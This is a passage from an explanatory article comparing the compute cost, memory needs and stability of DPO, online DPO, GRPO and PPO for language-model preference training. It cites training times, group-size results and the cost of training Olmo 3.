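|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Reference, whose outputs can be stored in advance | None | Two per prompt |
| Semi-online or online DPO | Reference and reward model | Several per prompt | Two per prompt |
| GRPO | Reward model, and a reference if there is a KL penalty | Several per prompt | The whole group |
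| PPO | Reference, reward model and value function | At least one per prompt | All of them |

In Li's experiments, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.33 GPU-hours with DPO and 2.8 with GRPO, about eight times as long. The 0.5-billion-parameter model took 0.07 GPU-hours with DPO and 6.1 with GRPO, nearly 90 times as long, and GRPO was slightly less accurate. The DPO times appear to leave out the time needed to generate the preference pairs, so DPO's advantage would be smaller for a developer who has no dataset yet.

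Online DPO loses most of this saving because it also has to sample and score a group of answers, but it updates the policy on only two of them. With groups of eight, that is a quarter of the answers GRPO processes in each update, so online DPO also needs less memory. Developers can instead use GRPO with smaller groups. Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four answers per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The drop from eight to four is larger than the drop Wu, Ma and colleagues reported from 16 to two, so how far a developer can shrink the group seems to depend on the task.

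Semi-online training also saves time, because separate machines can generate and score all the answers between synchronisations in parallel, without waiting for each update. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and eight for generation in most of their experiments. Synchronising every 100 updates worked in maths but was too unstable in chat, where 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts.

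GRPO can in principle reuse older answers too. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that methods of this kind can work with older answers if the developer limits how far each update moves the policy or chooses the data carefully. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this, because they ran GRPO only with fresh answers.

DPO training can be unstable even though it avoids reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and they reduced the problem by raising epsilon, the small constant that stops the Adam optimiser dividing by numbers close to zero. On maths problems, online DPO with a fixed reference policy could also collapse into very short answers. Both online DPO and GRPO made the policy's choice of tokens much less varied on maths problems, and adding a term to the DPO loss that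 rewards variety did not reliably prevent this.

Even with reinforcement learning, preference training can be a small part of a model's total cost. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think 32B in about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100 processors, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. The three later stages took about nine of those days, including repeated runs to choose the settings. Someone who starts from a finished open model pays only for these later stages. On a smaller scale, *WildTrace* (2026) reran the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model in one pass on eight GPUs, and its GRPO stage for 450 steps with eight answers to each prompt.
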